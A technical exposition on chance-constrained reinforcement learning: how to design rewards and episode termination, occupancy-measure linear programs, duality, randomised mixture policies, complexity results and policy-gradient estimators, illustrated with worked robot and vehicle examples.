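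They propose a second optimisation to find the safest of the optimal policies. As they write it, this step maximises E[a · S], the weighted probability of success, which is 0.25 for both policies in the example. The designer would have to maximise the unweighted probability E[S] to separate the two. They found no measurable ambiguity in their longer tasks.

The safe-optimal problem also assumes that costs are never negative. A designer who starts with rewards can define the cost as the highest possible reward minus the reward received. If the objective used positive rewards instead of costs, counting failed runs would improve it, and the agent would again have an incentive to exploit them.

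### Ending the episode at the first violation

A simpler approach is to end the episode when a violation occurs, so that the agent cannot collect any further reward. Whether this discourages violations depends on the sign of the rewards it would have received. Suppose that a task lasts ten steps and a violation at t = 2 ends it:

- If every step has a reward of +1, the violation reduces the total from 10 to 3. The agent has a reason to stay safe even without a constraint.
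- If every step has a reward of −1, for example for energy use, the violation improves the total from −10 to −3. With δ = 0.05, the agent will violate deliberately in 5% of episodes if it can.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, deal with the sign by adding a termination reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the optimal policy of the terminated problem is also optimal for the original constrained problem. Their analysis covers deterministic systems, and many of their tasks require the agent never to break the rule. In a random system where some violations are unavoidable, raising the penalty further and further pushes the agent towards the safest possible policy, however much reward that sacrifices. A designer who accepts a risk of δ still needs the constraint, or a penalty tuned to produce that risk.

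Another option is to add a constant to every reward to make them all positive. The agent should then receive the constant until the end of the horizon, even after it finishes its task. Otherwise, a delivery robot could increase its total reward by arriving late.

Sun and colleagues argue that an agent does not need to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. Ending episodes early also saves training time that the agent would spend exploring unsafe states. But an agent trained this way has no experience of those states, so its behaviour is unpredictable if the real system keeps running after a violation.

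In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. When every violation ended the episode, the robot learned nothing and its total reward was 0. They therefore made termination probabilistic. If a violation has a termination probability of p, the learning algorithm multiplies the current and future rewards by 1 − p, while the simulation continues. p grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum of 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces. For less serious constraints, they raised the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, the robot achieved an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for a competing constrained method.

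With probabilistic termination, later violations still reduce the agent's expected future reward. Five consecutive violations, each with termination probability p = 0.25, leave 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the reward that follows. *CaT* constrains the discounted share of time that the robot spends in violation, not the probability of any violation, and its termination probabilities only encourage the robot to respect that constraint.

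*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to catching a tumbling object and stopping its spin. The method penalises a hard impact when it happens, and good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot offset it. One weakness is that the method measures each violation against the largest recent violation of the same constraint anywhere in the task. If impacts during capture are ten times as large as those during detumbling, the detumbling impacts receive at most about a tenth of the maximum termination probability.

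### Letting the episode continue

If the episode continues, the designer can show the agent the flag, hide it, or show it and add a price for later violations. In the two-stage example, these choices compare with termination as follows:

| Design | Second-stage action after a first-stage violation | Expected reward | Episodes with two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag visible, one-time cost | Always risky | 4.84 | 0.40% |
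| Flag hidden, one-time cost | Risky with probability 0.104 | 4.625 | 0.04% |
| Flag visible, later violations priced high enough | Always careful | 4.60 | 0 |
| Episode ends at the violation | None | 4.44 | 0 |

All four designs have a violation probability of 0.05, and all four agents behave identically after a clean first stage.

Hiding the flag from the agent makes it stay cautious after a violation. The designer still uses the flag to calculate the cost, so the limit on the probability remains correct. However, a robot standing in a forbidden zone can tell from its position that a violation has occurred, and an agent with memory can reconstruct the flag. Hiding the flag also does not stop an agent from planning a low-cost failure from the start.

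A policy without memory may also perform worse. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) considers tasks in which the agent should reach a goal while keeping the probability of entering a forbidden state low. In some of these tasks, no safe policy that always treats the same state the same way achieves the optimal value.

A penalty on later violations directly discourages recklessness. After a violation in the two-stage example, the risky action earns 6 more units of reward than the careful one but has a 0.10 probability of causing a second violation, so a penalty of more than 60 per later violation makes the careful action better. If the designer subtracts this penalty from the reward, the constraint on the first violation stays exact.

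The designer can also include later violations in the constrained cost. If each one counts as much as the first, the constraint limits the expected number of violations, which Wachi and colleagues give as an upper bound on the probability of any violation. The probability therefore stays within the original limit, but the constraint is stricter than necessary. The cost can also reflect severity. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) counts each unsafe step by how far it exceeds the safety threshold, and safe steps cannot offset that amount.

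The probability of a first violation depends only on what the agent does while the flag is 0. A designer can therefore hand control to a separate recovery policy as soon as the flag becomes 1, without changing that probability. The agent should train with the recovery policy in place. Otherwise it may learn to cause violations to get rewards that the recovery policy will never collect.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

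If a violation destroys the system, the model should end the episode too. Schmid and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline that minimises fuel use. An aircraft that crashes burns no more fuel, but counting this as a saving makes no sense. The safe-optimal objective suits such cases, as does a termination penalty large enough to outweigh the savings. The safe-optimal objective is a poor guide if the system keeps running after a violation, because it usually gives failed runs a weight of 0, so the agent gains nothing by limiting further damage.

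Some harm is permanent but leaves the system running, as in the fishery. If the stock cannot recover, catching the remaining fish does it no further damage, and a visible flag with a one-time cost lets the agent catch them. The designer still has to make sure the agent does not gain by causing the collapse.

Reversible violations are often a legitimate way to save money. Schmid and colleagues mention a building that reaches 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C. Trading comfort against energy is reasonable here, but a one-time cost is a poor way to do it, because after a single warm hour in the morning the controller could leave the cooling off for the rest of the day at no further cost. A cost for each warm hour, or for each degree above the limit, gives the controller an incentive to bring the temperature back down.

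When each violation does new harm, later violations also need to incur a cost. A delivery drone that has hit one pedestrian can still hit another, and if only the first violation incurs a cost, the second collision adds nothing to the total.

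## Where the nonconvexity comes from and when it disappears

Whether a chance constraint is convex depends on the variables used to express it. The violation probability is a linear function of how often the agent visits each flagged state and takes each action there, so in those variables the rewritten expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ δ, is convex and linear programming can handle it. If the variables are steering angles, action probabilities or the weights of a neural network, the function is generally not linear and the constraint can be nonconvex. Schmid and colleagues list the nonconvex feasible region among the main obstacles to using chance constraints, and Miller and Wagner ran into the same difficulty in 1965.

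### Averaging visits and averaging decisions

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its points. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, but in a nonconvex problem an algorithm can get stuck at a poor one. Whether the policies that satisfy a risk limit form a convex set depends on how we average two policies.

Suppose a robot drives a course in two halves, and its motor overheats if it goes fast in both. The state records whether the motor is hot after the first half. Under policy A, the robot goes fast in the first half and slow in the second. Under policy B, it goes slow in the first half and fast in the second, whether or not the motor is hot. Neither policy ever overheats the motor.

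If we average the decisions, the robot goes fast with probability 0.5 in each half, so it overheats the motor with probability 0.25. If we average the visits instead, half of the episodes come from A and half from B. The motor is hot at the start of the second half only in the episodes from A, and in those the robot goes slow. The policy that produces these visits goes slow in the second half if the motor is hot and fast if it is cold, so it never overheats the motor.

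The occupancy measure records these visits. For the flagged process, let

μₜ(s, f, a) = Pr(sₜ = s, fₜ = f, aₜ = a).

The expected reward is the sum of μₜ(s, f, a) · r(s, a) over all steps, states, flags and actions. The violation probability is the sum of μₜ(s, 0, a) over all steps, all actions and all states s outside the safe set. Both are linear in μ.

Not every set of numbers is an occupancy measure. The numbers must be non-negative, must match the distribution of starting states at t = 0, and must balance from one step to the next:

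Σₐ μₜ₊₁(s′, f′, a) = Σ μₜ(s, f, a) · Pr(s′, f′ | s, f, a),

where the sum on the right runs over all s, f and a. These conditions are linear too, so the average of two occupancy measures satisfies them. Some policy must also produce the average. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the formula for discounted problems, and with a separate occupancy for each time step it reads

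πₜ(a | s, f) = μₜ(s, f, a) / Σₐ′ μₜ(s, f, a′).

If the agent never reaches a flagged state, the denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action there. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends the argument to continuous states by showing that any average of discounted occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a single randomised policy.

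### A linear program with no duality gap

With finitely many states, actions and steps, the designer's problem is now a linear program. The designer maximises a linear function of μ subject to the balance conditions and the extra constraint that the violation probability is at most δ. If each state has two flag values, a model with 1,000 states, 5 actions and 100 steps has a million variables.

Many algorithms do not handle the constraint directly. They subtract λ times the violation probability from the reward, where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, and solve an unconstrained problem. For each λ, let

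D(λ) = max over policies of [expected reward − λ · (violation probability − δ)].

D(λ) is never less than the best reward under the constraint, because for any policy that meets the constraint, the bracket is at least as large as the reward. The smallest value of D(λ) may be larger than the best constrained reward, and the difference is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, strong duality holds, and some λ makes D(λ) equal the best constrained reward. Strong duality holds for every linear program with a finite optimum. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this fact in its proof for constrained MDPs with discounting and finitely many states and actions. The same reasoning covers a finite horizon without discounting, since the state can include the time step.

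Schmid and colleagues prove strong duality in another way, which also works for continuous states and actions under mild continuity assumptions. They describe each policy by its expected cost and its probability of staying safe, and plot these two numbers as a point in the plane. A mixture policy draws one of several deterministic policies at the start of an episode, so its point is a weighted average of theirs. Mixture policies therefore fill in the convex hull of the deterministic points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. An optimal policy lies on the boundary of this hull, because otherwise some mixture would be just as safe at a lower cost. Every boundary point is either a deterministic point or lies on the segment between two of them, so an optimal policy never has to mix more than two deterministic policies. It is enough to consider mixtures, because every policy that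 randomises during the episode has the same cost and safety as some mixture.

### The price at which both routes tie

In the two-route example, the robot takes the short route with probability q, earns 4 + 6q on average and has a violation probability of 0.10q. With a multiplier λ and a limit of 0.05, the objective is

4 + 6q − λ(0.10q − 0.05) = 4 + 0.05λ + (6 − 0.10λ)q.

The coefficient of q is zero at λ = 60. At that price, the extra reward of 6 for the short route exactly pays for its extra violation probability of 0.10. For any smaller λ the coefficient is positive and the best choice is q = 1. For any larger λ it is negative and the best choice is q = 0. This gives

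D(λ) = 10 − 0.05λ for λ ≤ 60, and D(λ) = 4 + 0.05λ for λ ≥ 60.

The smallest value is D(60) = 7, which equals the best expected reward at q = 0.5, so there is no gap. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best expected reward increases with the limit δ, so raising δ from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 60 × 0.01 = 0.6.

Knowing the right λ is not enough to find the right policy. At λ = 60 every q gives the same objective value, so the designer has to use the constraint to choose q = 0.5. A designer who replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty for violations has the same problem, because no penalty makes q = 0.5 the unique optimum.

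A primal-dual method adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn. It finds the best policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the violation probability is above δ and lowers it if it is below. Let each update add 20 × (violation probability − 0.05) to λ, and start at λ = 59.5:

| Update | λ | Best route | Violation probability | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | Short | 0.10 | 60.5 |
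| 2 | 60.5 | Long | 0 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 59.5 | Short | 0.10 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 60.5 | Long | 0 | 59.5 |

A smaller step size makes λ swing less, but the violation probability still jumps between 0 and 0.10. If training stops after an odd number of updates, the final policy has twice the permitted risk. If it stops after an even number, the robot never takes the short route and earns 4 instead of 7. The violation probability averaged over the updates is the permitted 0.05, so the designer can save both policies and have the robot pick one at the start of each delivery, with probability 0.5 each. Bisection on λ finds such a pair more systematically.

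Schmid and colleagues prove that the violation probability never rises as λ increases, but it can jump at the optimal λ. The jump may be smaller in larger problems. In one of their 2024 examples, a simulated vehicle must reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.60. At the optimal λ, the lowest-cost policy succeeds 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45, and the safest succeeds 64.04% of the time at a cost of 13.57. Choosing the safest policy with probability 0.67 and the lowest-cost policy otherwise gives exactly 60%, at a cost of 12.55. In another example, the vehicle must stay in a safe set with probability 0.90. There, the two policies have the same cost and safety to the precision reported, so mixing them makes practically no difference.

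### Policies without randomness

Suppose the operator forbids the robot to randomise. Only q = 0 and q = 1 remain, with expected rewards of 4 and 10 and violation probabilities of 0 and 0.10. These two points do not form a convex set. The best policy within the limit earns 4, but the smallest value of D(λ) is still 7, because D(λ) is the better of the same two routes as before. The duality gap is therefore 3, and a multiplier method that returns 7 gives a reward that no permitted policy can achieve.

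The loss can shrink or vanish when the agent faces many different situations. Suppose the robot serves twenty customers, each equally likely to place the next order, and has the same two routes to each. It can always take the short route to ten of them and the long route to the others. It then earns 7 on average with a violation probability of 0.05, without flipping a coin, because which customer orders is already random.

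The agent also loses nothing by not randomizing if the limit is zero. A random policy that never causes a violation takes only safe actions, so the agent can always take the best of them. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument for budgets that the agent must never exceed. The argument fails for a positive limit, because the robot is not allowed to take the better of the two routes every time.

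### Steering angles and network weights

Control engineers often optimise over the controls themselves, without a policy that maps states to actions. Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle that extends 0.5 m to either side of its path. The control u shifts the vehicle sideways by u metres, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. With u = −1 or u = 1, the vehicle hits the obstacle with probability 0.048, just within a limit of 0.05. With their average, u = 0, it hits the obstacle with probability 0.90, so the set of allowed controls is not convex. If a coin toss decides between u = −1 and u = 1, and the vehicle applies the selected control, the risk stays at 0.048.

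The nonconvexity here comes from the shape of the safe set, which lies on both sides of the obstacle. If the vehicle had to stay inside a corridor, the safe positions would form an interval. Prékopa's results on logarithmically concave distributions would then imply that the permitted values of u also form an interval. Schmid and colleagues note that convex methods for joint constraints are faster to compute than theirs, but need convex safe sets and particular kinds of dynamics and noise. They also point out that a controller that plans a fixed sequence of inputs optimises over a very small class of deterministic policies. This can create a duality gap, which allowing mixtures of input sequences could close.

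Neural networks add another source of nonconvexity. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with all their connections, does not change its output, so the original and swapped networks have the same violation probability. Averaging the weights of these two networks makes the two units identical, so the new network generally computes something else and may exceed a limit on the violation probability that both networks satisfy. Policy networks also usually output the centre and spread of a single normal distribution, which cannot represent "left or right, but not straight ahead", because a normal distribution that covers both sides of the obstacle also covers the obstacle.

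### Agents that cannot see the flag

The linear program assumes that the policy may depend on the flag. If the agent cannot see it, its action probabilities must be the same for f = 0 and f = 1. In terms of visits, this requires

μₜ(s, 0, a) · Σₐ′ μₜ(s, 1, a′) = μₜ(s, 1, a) · Σₐ′ μₜ(s, 0, a′)

for every step, state and action. Each side is a product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear.

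A variation on the earlier two-stage example shows the effect. In each stage, the agent chooses between a careful action, which earns 4 without risk, and a risky action, which earns 10 and causes a violation with probability 0.10. The limit is δ = 0.10.

| What the agent can use | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | Risky first, then careful unless a violation has occurred | 14.60 |
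| One coin, tossed at the start | Risky in both stages with probability 0.526, otherwise careful in both | 14.32 |
| A new coin at each stage | Risky with probability 0.513 in each stage | 14.16 |

All three policies have a violation probability of 0.10. The single coin does better than two separate coins because it puts the risky actions in the same episodes, and two violations in one episode count only once. A flag-blind agent without memory cannot coordinate its choices like this. On a plot of reward against risk, its policies therefore lie below the line between "always careful" and "always risky", which leaves a duality gap even though the agent randomises.

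### Budgets on the total cost

Some chance constraints limit the probability that a total cost exceeds a budget, such as the probability that a drone uses more energy than its battery holds. Yi, Lu and Wu, in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study this constraint for discounted costs and describe the feasible set of policies as generally nonconvex. A policy's feasibility depends on the whole distribution of its total cost, and a policy based only on the current state cannot adjust for the cost already incurred.

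Ignoring the total used so far can make a policy much worse. Suppose the first step uses 0 or 1 units of energy at random, the budget is 1, and the second step offers a valuable action that uses 1 unit. An agent that knows its total takes the action whenever the first step used no energy, while one that doesn't must either give up the action or risk exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that, when the agent must never exceed the budget, ignoring the total can make a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two time steps.

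Adding the running total to the state makes the constraint linear again, but it may make the state space very large. If the possible costs at successive steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, thirty steps allow more than a billion different totals. A safety rule that allows no violations avoids this growth because it needs only the binary flag.

Yi and colleagues avoid the larger state space by testing policies one at a time. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples, simulate every deterministic policy in the estimated model, discard those that seem to break the limit and keep the best of the rest. The number of samples they need for the model grows with the inverse square of the smallest distance between any policy's violation probability and the limit. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With four actions, there are about a million deterministic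 policies for ten states and about a trillion for twenty.

### Flipping-based policies

A mixture policy tosses a coin once per episode. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that toss a coin at every step to choose between two actions, where both the actions and the coin's probability depend on the current state. The paper also uses a different constraint, which requires that whenever the system is in a safe state, the probability that it stays safe for the next T steps is at least 1 − α.

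For each state s, let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now and follows the optimal policy afterwards, and let P(s, a) be the probability of staying safe for the next T steps. Shen and colleagues show that the optimal distribution over actions maximises the average of Q while keeping the average of P at least 1 − α. Both averages are linear in the distribution. Each action can therefore be plotted as a point (P, Q) in the plane, and, as with mixtures of whole policies, an optimal distribution needs at most two actions. The proof requires a compact set of actions, continuous rewards and dynamics, and zero probability that the worst position during the T steps falls exactly on the boundary of the safe set. When α = 0, a deterministic policy is optimal.

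This result does not limit the risk of a whole deployment to α, because the window moves with the system. With T = 10 and α = 0.05, a run of 100 steps contains ten separate windows, and the probability of a violation can be as high as about 0.40 under the guarantee, the same as for ten independent steps that each have a 5% risk of violation.

They also prove a result that fits the joint constraint more closely. It covers parameterised policies, such as neural networks, under a limit on the probability of violation over T steps, averaged over starting states. The best random mixture of networks with a given architecture needs only two of them, each chosen with a fixed probability. This mixture is strictly better than any single network wherever the best single-network reward is a strictly convex function of the risk limit, meaning that each additional increment of permitted risk adds more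 reward than the last.

In the paper's numerical example, a point moves from (0, 0) to (15, 15) past dangerous regions, with noise in its actions. At a violation probability of 17%, the deterministic policy took a detour and had a mean reward of 0.8667. The flipping-based policy sometimes crossed the middle and otherwise took a more cautious detour, for a mean reward of 1.8259. At a limit of about 22%, the deterministic policy could cross the middle every time, and the advantage disappeared. Experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, constrained the expected cost instead. There, mixing improved two existing algorithms where the reward was a convex function of the cost limit and did not help elsewhere.

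In the practical procedure that Shen and colleagues describe, the agent randomly chooses a network at every time step, but the averages in their theorem for networks hold if the agent chooses once and keeps the same network for the episode. If one network steers a vehicle to the left of an obstacle and the other steers it to the right, choosing again at each step may make the vehicle switch repeatedly between the two directions and hit the obstacle.

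### How hard the exact problems are

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without randomisation, the task is much harder. Suppose the robot has a different pair of routes to each of n customers, and each short route has its own extra reward and risk. The best deterministic policy gives the short route to the set of customers that maximises total extra reward while keeping total risk within a limit. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for all cases is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

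A robot that can randomise can rank the customers by extra reward per unit of risk, take the short route to those at the top and choose a route at random for at most one customer. A deterministic robot can follow the same list but take the long route to that one customer, losing at most that customer's share of the reward.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) reviews which constrained problems are hard and gives new approximation algorithms. Its chance constraints are budgets on the total cost, so its hardness results for them do not apply to the flagged problem with randomised policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm for deterministic policies with one constraint. The algorithm comes as close to the optimum as the designer wants, in time polynomial in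 the problem size and the required accuracy. It covers expected-cost constraints, including the rewritten joint constraint.

| Constraint | Policies | Exact solution | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any violation, with the flag in the state | Randomised | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| One expected cost, including the flagged form | Deterministic | NP-hard | Near-optimal reward (McMahan, 2024) |
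| Two or more expected costs | Deterministic | Even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard | Optimal reward, each limit exceeded by at most ε (McMahan, 2025) |
| Probability that the total cost exceeds a budget | Deterministic or randomised | NP-hard | Optimal reward, budget and probability each exceeded by at most ε (McMahan, 2025) |
| Total cost never exceeds the budget at any time | Deterministic or randomised | NP-hard | Optimal reward, budget exceeded by at most ε (McMahan and Zhu) |

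The approximations in the last three rows assume that the costs are not too large, and the 2025 results also need a fixed number of constraints. If that number grows with the problem size, even finding a policy that exceeds each limit by at most ε can be NP-hard. A designer who needs a violation probability of at most δ can allow for the overrun by setting the limit to δ − ε and accepting a little less reward.

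A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. For one constraint, the time bound in the 2025 paper grows with the sixth power of the number of states and the seventh power of the horizon, so doubling both multiplies the bound by 8,192. For chance constraints, each state also includes the running total, so the number of states grows with the number of values that total can take.

### Is it acceptable to toss a coin over a risk?

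The exact solution of the two-route problem is an odd one for an operator to accept. Before each delivery, the robot tosses a coin, and if it comes up heads, the robot takes a route with a violation probability of 0.10, twice the limit. Anyone near the forbidden zone on such a delivery faces the full 10% risk, and the 5% average over all deliveries may be little comfort to them. McMahan and Zhu similarly complain that, under expectation and chance constraints in general, a policy's overall safety does not reassure an agent in the case where harm occurs. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the joint constraint measures safety only as an average over infinitely many trials. A single rocket launch has no series of trials over which the risk can average out. Accident investigators may also be unwilling to accept a random number as the reason for taking the dangerous option.

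But the limit applies before the coin toss, when every delivery has a 5% risk. Chance in the environment has the same effect as a coin, since a deterministic robot that takes the short route only in dry weather also has a higher risk on some days than on others. Avoiding the coin can make the distribution of risk worse. In the example with twenty customers, the deterministic robot always exposes deliveries to the same ten customers to a 10% risk, while the coin divides the risk equally among all twenty.

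This reply works for a warehouse robot that makes thousands of similar deliveries, if a slip causes a delay or damages a parcel. It is much weaker if the harm is serious and falls on people who have not agreed to the lottery. The operator can then require every route the robot might choose to meet the limit on its own. In the two-route example, this rules out the short route and lowers the expected reward from 7 to 4. The same objection applies to flipping-based policies, because their constraint applies to the average over the two candidate actions, and one of them may exceed the limit on its own.

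## Solving the exact problem with a model and from samples

The best policy under the exact constraint uses at most two deterministic policies, with one coin toss at the start of each episode to choose between them. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the state space is small enough to list, linear programming or dynamic programming will find both policies. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from sampled episodes. This is slower and less reliable, because the agent learns only whether a violation happened in each episode, and at a low risk limit almost no episodes contain one.

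### Two linear programs

The most direct method is to give a solver the linear program over visits. In their 2024 paper, Schmid and colleagues solve its dual instead, whose unknowns are the multiplier λ and a value Jₜ(s, f) for each time step and flagged state. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, there are about 200,000 unknowns instead of a million, though about a million constraints remain. They minimise a cost, such as energy, and ℓ(s, a) is the cost of one step. Leaving aside any cost for the final state, the first program maximises J₀ at the starting state subject to

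J_T(s, f) ≤ λ(f − δ), and

Jₜ(s, f) ≤ ℓ(s, a) + E[Jₜ₊₁(s′, f′)] for every action a.

The first condition adds λ to the cost of an episode with a violation and subtracts λδ from the cost of every episode. The second condition keeps each value at or below the cost of the best action. For a given λ, the maximum of J₀ is therefore the lowest combined cost that any policy can achieve. Since λ is also an unknown, the solver finds the optimal multiplier at the same time.

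The solution gives the right λ but not always a good policy. The objective doesn't raise the values of states that the best policy never visits, so these values can be too low and make a bad action look as good as the best one. Schmid and colleagues therefore solve a second program that fixes λ at its optimum and includes all the values in the objective, so that they rise to their correct levels. The designer can then see which actions tie for best in each flagged state, and use them to build the lowest-cost and the safest of the optimal policies. If the lowest-cost policy meets the limit, it solves the problem. Otherwise the agent chooses between the two at random, with the odds set so that the violation probability is exactly δ.

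The method was tested on a simulated vehicle with 121 grid positions, 12 actions and 15 time steps. On a desktop computer, the method took 391 seconds when the task was to stay in a safe set or to reach a target, and 579 seconds when the task was to do both. When the task was only to stay in the safe set, the safest policy did so with probability 94.7% at a cost of 11.87. Lowering the required probability to 90% reduced the cost to 3.63.

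These figures hold for the grid model. On the continuous system, the policy for the 90% requirement stayed safe in only 86.35% of 10,000 simulated runs, so its violation probability was about 0.14 instead of 0.10. In 2026, Schmid and colleagues derived a bound on this kind of loss in safety. On a regular grid, the bound is proportional to the cell width, and the designer can compensate for the loss by requiring a higher probability of safety in the grid model. But a finer grid soon requires much more computation, because halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

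### Dynamic programming with bisection

Dynamic programming treats λ as a known price and finds the best policy at that price. It works backwards from W_T = 0 with the recursion

Wₜ(s, f) = maxₐ { r(s, a) − λ · c(s, f) + E[Wₜ₊₁(s′, f′)] }

and records the best action in each flagged state. Schmid and colleagues write the problem with costs and apply the price at the end of the episode, which gives the same result. Their algorithm combines the recursion with a search over λ:

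1. Find the safest policy. If its violation probability is above δ, no policy meets the limit.
2. Find the policy with the highest reward. If its violation probability is at most δ, it solves the problem.
3. Otherwise, start with a range for λ from 0 to (highest reward − reward of the safest policy) / (δ − lowest violation probability).
4. Run the recursion at the midpoint and calculate the violation probability of the resulting policy. If it is above δ, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the range. If not, it becomes the new upper end.
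5. Repeat step 4 until a mixture of the policies at the two ends is close enough to optimal.

In the two-stage example, each stage offers a careful action (reward 4, no risk) and a risky action (reward 10, violation probability 0.10). Choosing the careful action in both stages earns 8, and choosing the risky action in both earns 20. With δ = 0.04, the initial range for λ is therefore 0 to (20 − 8)/0.04 = 300.

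| Step | λ | Best policy | Violation probability | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Careful in both stages | 0 | 0 to 150 |
| 2 | 75 | Careful in both stages | 0 | 0 to 75 |
| 3 | 37.5 | Risky in both stages | 0.19 | 37.5 to 75 |
| 4 | 56.25 | Risky in both stages | 0.19 | 56.25 to 75 |
| 5 | 65.625 | Risky first, then careful unless a violation has occurred | 0.10 | 65.625 to 75 |

At step 5, the recursion starts with the second stage. After a violation, the risky action carries no further penalty and is worth 10. After a clean first stage, it is worth 10 − 6.56 = 3.44, so the careful action, worth 4, is better. In the first stage, the risky action is worth 10 − 6.56 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.04, and the careful action is worth 4 + 4 = 8.

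The policies at the two ends of the range now have violation probabilities of 0.10 and 0. If the agent chooses the riskier one with probability 0.4, the violation probability is exactly 0.04 and the expected reward is 0.4 × 14.6 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.64.

The stopping rule uses a bound on how far the mixture can be from the optimum. If the agent chooses the safer policy with probability p, the shortfall is at most

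p(1 − p) × (width of the range for λ) × (difference between the two violation probabilities).

Here the bound is 0.6 × 0.4 × 9.375 × 0.10 = 0.225. The mixture is already optimal, but the bound shows this only as the range narrows. The worst-case error halves with each step, so 27 steps guarantee an error below one millionth.

If δ equals the lowest achievable violation probability, the formula in step 3 divides by zero, and there may be no finite λ at which the best policy meets the limit. A large λ still keeps the violation probability close to δ, because the excess is at most the reward difference divided by λ. With a reward difference of 12, λ = 12,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.001.

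Schmid and colleagues ran the algorithm on a vehicle problem with 2,500 grid positions, 8 headings and 20 time steps. The vehicle had to stay out of the lowest-cost part of the map with probability 0.6. The search reached an accuracy of one millionth after 20 iterations and found a policy with a cost of 4,122.

The flag also saves some computation. After a violation, λ no longer affects any decision, so the designer can calculate the best policy for f = 1 once and repeat the recursion only for the safe states, where f = 0, each time λ changes.

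### The gradient of the probability of staying safe

Without a model, the designer can only run a policy and observe the results. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π_θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that improves the objective. For the joint constraint, they need the gradient of the probability of staying safe.

A small change in θ does not affect whether a recorded episode was safe. It does affect how likely the policy was to produce that episode, and the likelihood-ratio method uses this:

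1. Let G be 1 if an episode e is safe throughout and 0 otherwise. The probability of e, P_θ(e), is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions.
2. The probability of staying safe is the sum of P_θ(e) · G(e) over all episodes. Only P_θ depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of ∇P_θ(e) · G(e).
3. Because ∇P_θ = P_θ · ∇log P_θ, this sum equals the expectation E[G · ∇log P_θ(e)].
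4. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero and only the actions remain.

The result is

∇Pr(safe) = E[G · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

The gradients of the log-probabilities are called scores. The agent knows its own action probabilities, so it can calculate the scores without a model of the environment. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula by working through the episode one step at a time. To their knowledge, they were the first to give an explicit gradient for these constraints.

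The two-route robot provides a check on the formula. If the parameter is q, the probability of taking the short route, the score is 1/q for the short route and −1/(1 − q) for the long one. The robot takes the short route and stays safe with probability 0.9q, and takes the long route, which is always safe, with probability 1 − q. The formula gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.10, which matches the derivative of the probability of staying safe, 1 − 0.10q.

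### Two estimators and their variance

The whole-episode estimator, which Chen and colleagues call SPG-REINFORCE, runs one episode and multiplies G by the sum of the scores. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero whenever the episode contains a violation. If a robot drives safely for 90 steps and then hits a wall, the 90 safe steps contribute nothing to the estimate.

Their second estimator, SPG-Actor-Critic, weights each score separately. The weight at step t is zero if a violation has occurred by then. Otherwise, it is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, given the current state and action. A second learned function, the critic, estimates this probability. In the robot-and-wall example, each of the first 90 actions now contributes to the estimate according to how safe it was.

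The second estimator should have lower variance. Once the state and action are fixed, G still varies with later events, and the critic removes this variation by replacing G with an average. Chen and colleagues prove that using the critic does not increase the variance of the sum of the weights over an episode. But their proof leaves out the scores, and they describe the claim for the full estimator as an intuition. At any single step, the argument holds with the score included, because the state and action determine the score. This does not prove the claim for the sum over steps, because the terms are correlated.

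The reduction can also be small. For the two-route robot at q = 0.5, the true gradient is −0.10 and the variances are as follows:

| Weight on the score | Variance of a one-episode estimate | Episodes for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| G (whole episode) | 3.79 | 37,900 |
| Exact critic | 3.61 | 36,100 |
| G − 1 | 0.19 | 1,900 |
| Exact critic − 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

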